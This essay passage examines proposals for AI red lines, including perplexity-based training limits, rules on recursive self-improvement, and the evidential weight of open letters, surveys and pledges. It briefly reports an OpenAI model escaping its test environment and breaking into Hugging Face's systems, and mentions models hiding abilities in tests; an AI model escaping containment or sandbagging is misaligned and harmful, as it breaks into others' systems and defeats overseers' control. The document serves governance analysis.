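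Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to a first limit and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes this proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

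Perplexity is a useful measure because it is a single number that a developer can calculate before turning the model into a product. A limit on perplexity would also account for more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A model probably has less opportunity to hide its ability in a test of raw prediction than in an exam it might recognise, though nobody should rely on that.

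Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4, and if the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although its prediction is no better. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. But *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that each laboratory also tests its models on its own private code. A fair comparison would need one set of texts that no laboratory had trained on, so an outside body would have to write or collect them and keep them secret.

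Kaplan's main objection, in his reply of 4 December, is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. The Rupture Brief uses Kaplan's figures to show that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of what the company achieved in that time.

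Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. If laboratories could not lower the loss further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be a more dangerous path. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

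These objections rule out a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan offered to work on shared measures, so the two are closer than the exchange might suggest. Both still leave work for the drafter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that OpenAI's leaders did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses their post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's plan for a fixed first limit, but no laboratory can breach that limit until somebody sets the number.

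Perplexity is the wrong measure for the self-improvement example in any case. A laboratory that had handed all its research to AI would comply as long as its models' perplexity stayed above the permitted minimum, while a laboratory that did all its research by hand would be in breach if a model's perplexity fell below it. A perplexity limit can restrict what self-improvement produces, but a drafter who cares about human control over the process needs a different test.

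### Absolute bans and graded thresholds

The best argument for an absolute ban is that it leaves less to negotiate. If no AI system may retrain itself without permission, an inspector who finds one case has found a breach, and the developer can't reply that the improvement was small or that its safeguards were good. A threshold gives a company a reason to stay just under the number and to dispute the measurement, as the argument over 1.97 shows. A ban also suits harms that nobody can undo. If one escaped copy could be too many, there is no point in working out how much unauthorised self-copying to tolerate.

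Graded thresholds are better suited to activities that are useful in small amounts and dangerous in large ones. A ban on AI assistance in AI research would cover ordinary programming tools, and developers would either ignore it or persuade the regulator to interpret it so narrowly that it had no effect. Thresholds also make agreement easier because, as Open Philanthropy notes, commitments to act only if a model reaches a certain capability are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Somebody who thinks rapid self-improvement is decades away can accept a strict rule about it because they expect no burden from it until then.

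A threshold fails if nobody can measure what it refers to. Direct tests are possible for some dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes giving novices a simulated sequence of steps in a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and measuring how much the model increases their success. A regulator could set a threshold on that increase. The speed of AI research has no such direct test, and METR's alternative analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate.

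Self-improvement includes both kinds of problem, so a drafter would do well to combine the two forms. A text might read:

1. No developer may allow an AI system to train or modify a model unless a named employee has examined and approved that training run in advance.
2. If a regulator cannot rule out that a developer's models are improving at 1.5 times their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, the developer must not start training a more capable model until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

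By METR's figures, the second clause would already apply to Anthropic. The first would settle the case of the thousand agents working overnight, because a manager's approval the next morning would come too late. It would not stop an employee from approving hundreds of runs a day without reading them, so the drafter might limit how many one person may approve. It also leaves out improvements to the software around a model, such as the tools it can use, which can make a system more capable without any training.

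## Collecting signatures and judging whose agreement they show

Details that make a red line easier to enforce also give some people a reason not to sign. The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves out most such details, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state, senior staff of AI companies and the actor Stephen Fry. It is hard to tell what the signatories all agree on, or whether AI researchers in general agree with them.

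### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Three organisations led the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments; and CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025 at the UN's eightieth-anniversary meeting. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reported over 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. The campaign's website now reports more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

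The signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and increase dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. They urge governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but they don't name any red lines themselves.

In the questions and answers on the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers say they want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together. They therefore offer ten examples of red lines without asking anyone to endorse them. One would ban deploying systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. Another would ban developing systems that people could not immediately switch off if they lost control of them.

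Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign. A campaigner against autonomous weapons and a researcher worried about self-copying AI could both support it, even if neither cared much about the other's subject. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI signed, as did Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The organisations that signed include Z.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, but none of the large American AI companies. With a fixed list that banned mass surveillance and self-improving AI, the organisers would probably have lost some of these signatories, and governments would have had something specific to reject.

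The drawback is that nobody can count the supporters of any particular red line. A government that wants to ban self-copying AI can't cite 300 signatures in favour, because signing didn't mean endorsing that particular ban. States could also come close to meeting the request by agreeing to one weak prohibition that they already observe.

The organisers later held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six fields "surfaced independently" at every one. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the organisers convened the workshops and their own examples cover all six fields. People who agree that offensive hacking belongs on a list of red lines may also still disagree about what to prohibit.

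The campaign invites only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign. Its team sends a confirmation email and reviews each submission before publishing the name. These checks should keep out most impostors and joke submissions. They also let the organisers decide who is prominent enough to be listed, so the number of signatures measures the organisers' reach among well-known people rather than support in any one profession.

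The questions and answers have changed since the launch and now cite a March 2026 report on chemical weapons, which people who signed in September 2025 could not have read. The organisers warn that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views, so it is safest to attribute only the short text of the call to its signatories.

### A narrower request a year later

In September 2026, with three months left and governments yet to open negotiations, CeSIA and The Future Society made a more specific request. They published "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement" with AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety alongside diplomatic events. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) gives the text, dated 24 September.

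The signatories want governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. They object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and propose turning those limits into a common threshold that somebody independent verifies. They also make three supporting requests:

- An independent authority should require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems that only the company's own staff use.
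- Auditors should decide what to test and be free to publish their findings.
- Companies should report serious incidents quickly and publicly, and governments should prepare a joint response that includes ways to shut systems down.

This text settles two of the choices that the Global Call left open, by requiring developers to comply and outsiders to check that they do. It does not set the threshold. Its limit is also not a red line in the strict sense, because it would end once self-improvement is safe.

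Twenty-two organisations and nine individuals had signed by 28 September. Four days is too short for a fair comparison with the Global Call, but a narrower request probably has fewer potential supporters. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over the risks and timing of recursive improvement, and over whether it is possible at all. The study selected participants for the diversity of their views, so it can't be used to estimate the size of each camp. The September statement contains no claim to represent scientists. Its organisers call it a civil society statement, and many of the signatory organisations exist to work on AI safety or governance.

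### Superintelligence and containment

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, a single sentence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it.

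The Future of Life Institute gathered well-known names first and then opened the statement to everyone. According to People Matters, NBC News counted more than 800 signatories the evening before the launch. The institute announced over 15,000 the next day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000. The early names covered an unusual political range, from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry also signed.

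Supporters could sign on the statement's own website or through Eko, a campaigning organisation. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) notes, with a question mark, that signing through Eko seemed to involve lighter checks and to add to the same total. If so, the 50,000 signatures include some that were barely checked. Either way, the total is weak evidence of what scientists think, because it counts a member of the public the same as a professor of machine learning.

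The signatories disagree about whether they asked for a ban. Russell, who signed, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings fit the wording because the prohibition can be lifted if certain conditions are met. Someone who expects that to happen soon can read it as a safety requirement, while someone who expects it never to happen can read it as a ban. The prohibition also depends on scientific consensus, but the statement includes no way to measure it.

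The scientists who wrote an open letter on containment in October 2026 were responding to events that had already happened. During tests that summer, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers disclosed similar incidents. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) makes three recommendations:

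1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt much stronger containment immediately, and should at first disconnect such models from the internet by default.
2. An international body should standardise the best methods of alignment and containment for models that do need outside access, and keep a record of failures.
3. Organisations must report security incidents involving failed containment to this body, which would eventually make them public.

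David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and computer security. Riehl's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) counts nearly 70 Canadians among the signatories. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the signatories come from 34 countries.

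The letter lists 420 names with a title, institution and country for each, so readers can look people up. It does not describe how the organisers invited or checked the signatories. One entry has the same first name twice and no surname, which suggests that nobody proofread the whole list.

Both headlines go further than the letter. The proposed body would write standards and keep records, but the signatories do not ask for it to be able to punish companies that ignore the standards. A signatory who would oppose an international AI regulator could therefore be reported as demanding one. Organisers can reduce this risk by stating in the press release what the signatories are not asking for.

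Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Reuters reports his view that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. This is a weak objection to this letter, because the signatories themselves write that one can see the incidents as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice, and they never mention extinction. LeCun may object to their claim that better alignment is also needed, or he may not have wanted to join a group headed by Hinton and Bengio. It is unclear whether anybody asked him to sign.

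That uncertainty applies to every name missing from these lists, because the organisers of the Global Call and of the two letters publish the names of people who agreed to sign, but not the names or number of those who were asked and did not.

### Working out whom the signatures represent

Organisers of an open letter count only the people who sign it. People who disagree with the letter and people who never saw it are both missing from the list, so the number of signatures gives a minimum for how many people agree, but not a maximum.

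The number of signatures gives only a minimum for support, and that minimum is low relative to the size of the field. To find people to survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024. Even if all 420 signatories of the containment letter were in this group, they would make up only 0.25% of it. Support within the group would then be anywhere from 0.25% to nearly 100%.

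A much better denominator would be the number of people the organisers invited. If 420 of 500 invited professors signed, the letter would be strong evidence of agreement among the people approached, but the same 420 signatures from 20,000 invitations would be weak evidence. Anyone organising a statement can easily publish this number and should do so, even if it might be embarrassing.

Organisers also collect signatures through personal networks. About one in six signatories of the containment letter is Canadian, which probably reflects where the letter circulated more than any special Canadian interest in containment. The lists overlap, so adding up their totals would count some people more than once. Hinton and Bengio signed the Global Call, the superintelligence statement and the containment letter, and all four founders of IDAIS signed the Global Call.

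A signatory's field matters more for some requests than for others. The containment letter calls for better isolation of software, and its signatories include security specialists who know the subject well, such as Dan Boneh of Stanford and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon. Economists and former diplomats who signed the Global Call are well placed to judge whether states could agree on a treaty, but their signatures are poor evidence about how soon AI might escape human control.

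Where signatories work can make their signatures stronger or weaker evidence of agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Pachocki and Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international mechanism that could control the pace of frontier AI, particularly of automated AI research. Unlike academics who sign such requests, they were asking for a limit on their own work, and they had seen models that outsiders had not. But Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026) points out that regulation raises the cost of entering the market and could strengthen the leading companies, so a company scientist who sincerely fears the technology might also gain from the rule.

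The last check is whether the signatories accept the whole text. At Asilomar in 2017, the organisers held a vote on each principle but not on the full list. An open letter has the opposite problem, because a signature covers everything and doesn't show which parts the signer dislikes. A security researcher might sign the containment letter for its first recommendation despite doubts about the international body. Organisers could find out by asking each signatory to tick the recommendations they support and publishing the totals.

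Some organisers avoid the problem by writing very little. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement was meant to help. A short text leaves less to disagree with but, as Russell's remark about the superintelligence statement shows, it can also let people agree to different things by signing the same words.

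### What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys have an advantage over open letters because they also record people who disagree. They have their own problem with people who don't answer.

| Survey | Researchers who answered | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | Median answer of 5% for the probability of human extinction or a similar disaster |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4.3% to 7.6% | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
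| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 | 8% | 41% saw both high risks and high benefits |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In a mid-2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked authors to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. They also summarise the survey by Bao and colleagues.

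The two response rates for the London survey come from different ways of counting. The researchers invited 99,516 people and 7,595 started the survey, which gives their figure of 7.6%. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited, which is close to the 4% in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey by Grace and colleagues, uses the lower figure to argue that its own method was better. Counted the same way, its response rate was about three times as high as the London survey's.

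The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the same person could have contributed to both. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about job losses, which are far more likely. The 3% is also less striking beside the other answers. Respondents named so many different worries that the most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6%, and misinformation 8.8%. Worries about alignment and control were a separate category, with another 4%.

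Neither result shows how many researchers would support a red line. Someone who thinks extinction fairly unlikely may still want to ban self-copying AI as a precaution, while someone who worries about extinction may think a ban unworkable. In a more relevant survey, reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is better evidence of current opinion than surveys from 2023 and 2024, because AI has become much more capable since. But some of that majority may favour only slowing development, so the survey doesn't show majority support for stopping it, which a prohibition would require.

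Low response rates leave room for large errors. About 15% of the people invited to take the AI Impacts survey responded, and about half of them put the probability of disaster at 5% or more. The share among everyone invited could in principle range from 7.5%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower number, to 92.5%, if none would have.

AI Impacts has good reasons to think the true figure is not near either end of the range. Its invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, it paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%, so activists can't have produced the figure.

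This does not fully answer the objection of Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, who read the questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts knows of a few such refusals and thinks they are too rare to change the result. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

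Open letters are much more exposed to self-selection than either survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. People arriving at a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers. Slightly different wording and a gap of more than two years probably account for part of the difference. Signing a letter selects for agreement more directly than attending an event does, because everyone who signs has chosen to support a particular conclusion.

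An organiser who wants to know how far experts agree could instead use a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to rank AI risks with 272 experts. Such a panel is still hand-picked, but the method records how much its members disagree. A drafter could use it to test the wording of a red line before asking for signatures.

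### Overstated agreement and present harms

Organisers sometimes claim more agreement than they have shown. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told a meeting during the UN's anniversary week that the Global Call represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. That may be true of the people who signed it, but nobody had measured opinion among those who didn't. When the superintelligence statement came out, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans were against a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The 95% figure rests on a poll in which 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and it counts everyone else as an opponent, including anyone who was unsure. His claim about experts applies the view of those who signed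 to experts in general.

The better-supported claim from the same poll was that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. Aguirre used the poll to answer the charge that a few specialists were deciding for everybody. He said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and that the institute had. A national poll is a reasonable reply to that charge, at least for one country, but it doesn't measure whether scientists agree.

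AI Impacts makes a more modest argument for its survey that also applies to open letters. A fairly small number of worried researchers is enough to disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Signatures from Hinton, Bengio and senior scientists at OpenAI are more than enough to do so.

The other main criticism concerns the letters' subject. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public. When they gave researchers a list of possible harms, the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three in an earlier survey. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the findings as very different from some computer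 scientists' warnings of long-term, existential threats.

The organisers of the Global Call can answer much of this from their own text, which names disinformation, the manipulation of children and violations of human rights. Their examples include bans on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and on chatbots that pretend to be human. Kate Crawford, who is best known for her work on AI's harm to people and the environment, signed the call. Yet at the launch the organisers described recent cases of delusion and suicide involving AI as "only early glimpses of far greater dangers that lie ahead". A critic could fairly reply that a death is a harm in itself, whether or not greater dangers follow.

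The superintelligence statement is easier to criticise on this point because its one sentence covers only a technology that does not yet exist. The Future of Life Institute has since signed a broader text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious groups. Many of the unions' members could lose work to AI, so the unions' endorsement adds a perspective that a list of computer scientists lacks, though it does not show how many members agree.

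Dietterich would not answer the AI Impacts survey because of its emphasis on existential risk, but he signed the containment letter, which was about break-ins that had already happened and included specific measures to prevent more. Such a letter could win over a critic who had been put off by a question about extinction.

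## Reading what a signature commits someone to

Whether a signature binds the signatory depends on the wording. "We will not build autonomous weapons" is a promise that signatories can break. Those who sign "We urge governments to ban autonomous weapons" are asking others to act, and they have done everything the sentence requires of them once they sign.

### Five things to find in each sentence

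To work out what a statement commits its signatories to, a reader can take it one sentence at a time and look for five things:

1. the subject, which may be the signatories, a government, a company or an AI system
2. the verb
3. the addressee, meaning whoever would have to change what they do
4. the date by which they would have to do it
5. what follows if they don't

The verb is usually the best guide to what a signature commits someone to. "We will" is a promise. "Should" and "must" express a view about what somebody ought to do, which commits a signatory only if it applies to them. "Urge", "call on", "request" and "recommend" describe what the signatories do by signing, so they can't later fail to do it.

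The grammatical subject of a red line can mislead readers about who has to act. The subject of the Beijing line on self-copying, quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'*, is an AI system, so the reader has to search the rest of the statement for the people who must prevent the copying.

The table applies the method to five statements.

| Statement | Usual subject | Main verbs | Who would have to act | Date | After a breach | Duty on the signatory |
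|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | Research teams, AI systems | Should | Researchers, developers, investors | None | Nothing stated | A moral duty, if he or she works on AI |
| Barcelona, 2017 | Practitioners, AI systems, public agencies | Should, call upon | Practitioners, European agencies, funders, companies | None | Nothing stated | To take care when applying AI |
| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | AI systems, governments | Should | Governments and developers | Registration of models to start immediately | Countries with inadequate rules lose market access | None, unless he or she runs a developer |
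| IDAIS London, 2026 | Governments and developers | Should | Governments and developers | None for the main proposal | Left to the proposed legal compact | None, unless he or she runs a developer |
| Global Call, 2025 | The signatories | Urge | Governments | End of 2026 | Enforcement that governments would have to agree on | None |

The last three texts place their duties on governments and companies. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of policy documents, classifies the Beijing statement as applying mainly to government, and AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) does the same for the Venice one. Confusingly, the database also lists both as "enacted", though they were enacted by the scientists who signed them, not by a legislature.

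What a signature commits someone to can depend on their job. The chief executive of Zhipu AI signed in Beijing, where the scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A journalist could reasonably ask him what share his company spends. A professor who signed the same sentence has no such budget, so she is only asking developers to do this.

The Global Call's deadline is useful even though it binds nobody. On 1 January 2027 anyone will be able to check whether governments have reached the agreement the signatories asked for.

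### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

A year after Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement in which signatories limited their own conduct. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) calls on governments to pass laws against weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Because such laws did not exist, the signatories promise that they "will neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. The subject of the promise is "we" and the verb is "will", so the signatories themselves have to act.

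The institute announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. Its press release says that more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The organisations included Google DeepMind, University College London and the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) adds that DeepMind's three co-founders signed as individuals. The counter on the pledge's page now shows 5,218.

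The promise is much firmer than anything in the Asilomar principles, but three parts of it are open to argument. "Support" might cover only paying for a weapons programme, or also publishing an image-recognition method that a weapons company later uses. "Without human intervention" may or may not describe an attack that the machine has chosen but a soldier has two seconds to cancel. Since the signatories adopted the standard because laws were absent, one of them could argue that the promise lapses as soon as governments pass a law, even a weak one.

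There is very little evidence on whether signatories have kept the pledge. It doesn't require them to report their contracts, and it names nobody to investigate complaints. The institute publishes the number of signatures but no record of compliance. Outsiders have to rely on company announcements, which can be hard to interpret. In February 2025, for example, Google, which owns DeepMind, removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons. This does not show that DeepMind has broken the pledge, because a company can drop a promise without building weapons. But it makes the pledge more important, because it is one of the few remaining public promises on the subject that DeepMind signed.

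Even if every signatory had kept the promise, that would be hard to interpret, because most of the individuals who signed probably never had an offer to work on such weapons and so gave up nothing by keeping it. A better test would look only at what signatories who could have made money by breaking the promise, such as makers of drones and military robots, did when an offer came.

### The December 2026 letter to company staff

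On 8 December 2026, the American magazine The Nation published "An Open Letter to Frontier AI Lab Engineers and Researchers", by Ira Helfand and Philip Webber. The signatories included Stuart Russell and Dmitry Muratov, a Russian newspaper editor who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Most of the others came from four organisations that have also won the Peace Prize: Pugwash, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and the International Peace Bureau.

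Reports differ on how many people signed. The Nation (2026) reports over 40 disarmament leaders besides Muratov and Russell, while the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) reports over 35. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reports 44 Nobel Peace Prize winners, which must be a mistake, because leading an organisation that won the prize doesn't make a person a laureate.

Cailian Press quotes the main request, which is for staff at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to write down in advance what would show that the technology had become too dangerous to keep developing. They are asked to consider sharing these limits with colleagues or the public, and to speak out or leave if their company passes one.

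Under the five-part method, this is another request, and its signatories promise nothing themselves. But an engineer can write down a limit immediately, without the agreement between governments that a treaty requires. Doing so is also a promise about the engineer's own conduct, which most of the statements since 2023 lack.

Setting a limit early helps because AI improves in small steps. Each new model may look only a little more worrying than the last, so an employee who judges each release separately may never find the right moment to object. If she had written in January, "I will resign if the company lets a model train its successor without a person approving the run," she might have got used to the idea of such training by December, but she would still have the sentence. A private limit is easy to rewrite, so sharing it with even one colleague makes it stronger. The wording matters as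 much as it does in a treaty, because a vague limit such as "I will leave if things become unsafe" would allow her to stay through almost anything.

In its subheading, The Nation urges staff to act "before their leverage disappears". As AI takes over more research, a company will depend less on any one researcher, and a threat to resign will have less effect. The magazine printed a photograph of Joseph Rotblat above the letter and described him in the caption as the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. The project built the bomb without him, but he went on to help found Pugwash and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with it.

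Two months earlier, Yoshua Bengio had gone further, telling researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies in an open letter published by the newsletter Transformer (Bengio, 2026). Under the December letter, they can stay until their company passes a limit they have chosen. This partly answers the objection that if everyone cautious leaves, only the less cautious will remain to build the systems, but the people with the strictest limits would still leave first.

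Speaking out can also be risky. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned before he argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants. OpenAI fired three other safety researchers that month, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The company blamed a breach of trust and told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". If the three are right about their former colleagues, though, some staff will keep their limits private whatever the reason for the firings. Employees who mean to follow the letter's advice would do well to agree on a limit as a group, since a company can replace one person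 more easily than fifty.

### Signing as an individual or for an employer

The job title beside a name identifies the signatory. It doesn't commit the employer unless the signatory has the authority to speak for the employer and signs on its behalf.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has separate signature forms for individuals and organisations. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, signed as individuals, and neither company is on the list of organisations. The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* also prints job titles. Of its 1,171 signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and his co-authors. Their signatures are good evidence of opinion inside the company, but OpenAI itself had not asked for anything.

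The difference between a personal signature and an organization's matters when people change jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three DeepMind founders who signed the weapons pledge, has since moved to Microsoft. He is still bound by his signature in whatever he works on there, and DeepMind is still bound by its own, but neither signature binds Microsoft.

An organisation's signature also raises the question of whom it covers. University College London signed the weapons pledge, and a robotics professor who arrived five years later may never have heard of it. An organisation that signs should therefore publish who approved the decision, which staff the pledge applies to, and whether it covers their work for outside clients.

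A company that signs a statement also commits only to what the text says. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) signed the Global Call as an organisation, but the text only urges governments to reach an agreement, so Z.ai took on no more of a duty than individual signatories such as Stephen Fry.

### When a public promise has legal force

A company that asks governments for a treaty makes no claim about its own products, so a court has nothing to enforce. But if the company makes a promise about its own conduct, laws against deception may apply even without a signed contract.

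The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. It looks for claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2014 it accused Snapchat of deceiving users by promising that their messages would disappear, when recipients had several ways to save them. Snapchat settled and accepted 20 years of outside monitoring of its privacy practices. If an AI company advertised that it never releases a model until outside experts have tested it, and then released one untested, the commission could compare the advertisement with the facts. It could do much less with a vague claim such as "we are committed to safe AI", because there is little to check it against.

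The promise may not have to appear in an advertisement. Nike used press releases and letters to defend conditions in its suppliers' factories, and in 2002 the Supreme Court of California ruled that these statements could count as commercial speech, which is subject to false advertising law. Nike settled the case the next year, so no court decided whether the statements were false. An open letter in which a company describes its own safety practices might also count as commercial speech.

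Courts are more forgiving of general ideals. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code. The court held that such a code is aspirational. EU consumer law makes a similar distinction. Under its directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a code of conduct can be misleading if the company has advertised that it follows the code, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect what customers decide to buy.

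These rules give company lawyers a reason to prefer principles to red lines. "AI should benefit everyone" is almost impossible to breach, while "we will not build weapons that choose their own targets" might one day be used as evidence in a lawsuit. If a company will sign only after the organiser changes "will" to "should", the organiser learns something about the company's intentions, or at least about its lawyers' fears.

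California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, forbids frontier AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances.

All of these laws punish deception rather than dangerous conduct. A company can usually avoid them by announcing that it is withdrawing a promise before acting against it. They also barely apply to individual scientists, because a professor who breaks the weapons pledge has not used it to sell anything.

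### Whether non-binding statements work

Any effect that most signatures have must therefore come from outside the law, for example through reputation. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that Nobel and Turing Award winners had signed a statement calling the company unsafe. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, also signed. Anthropic has built much of its public image on safety, so the statement attacked something it values. The Associated Press reported that the shares closed 17% up on the first day, so investors were not visibly put off. However, the shares might have risen further without the statement, and the company's customers and staff may care more about safety than its shareholders do.

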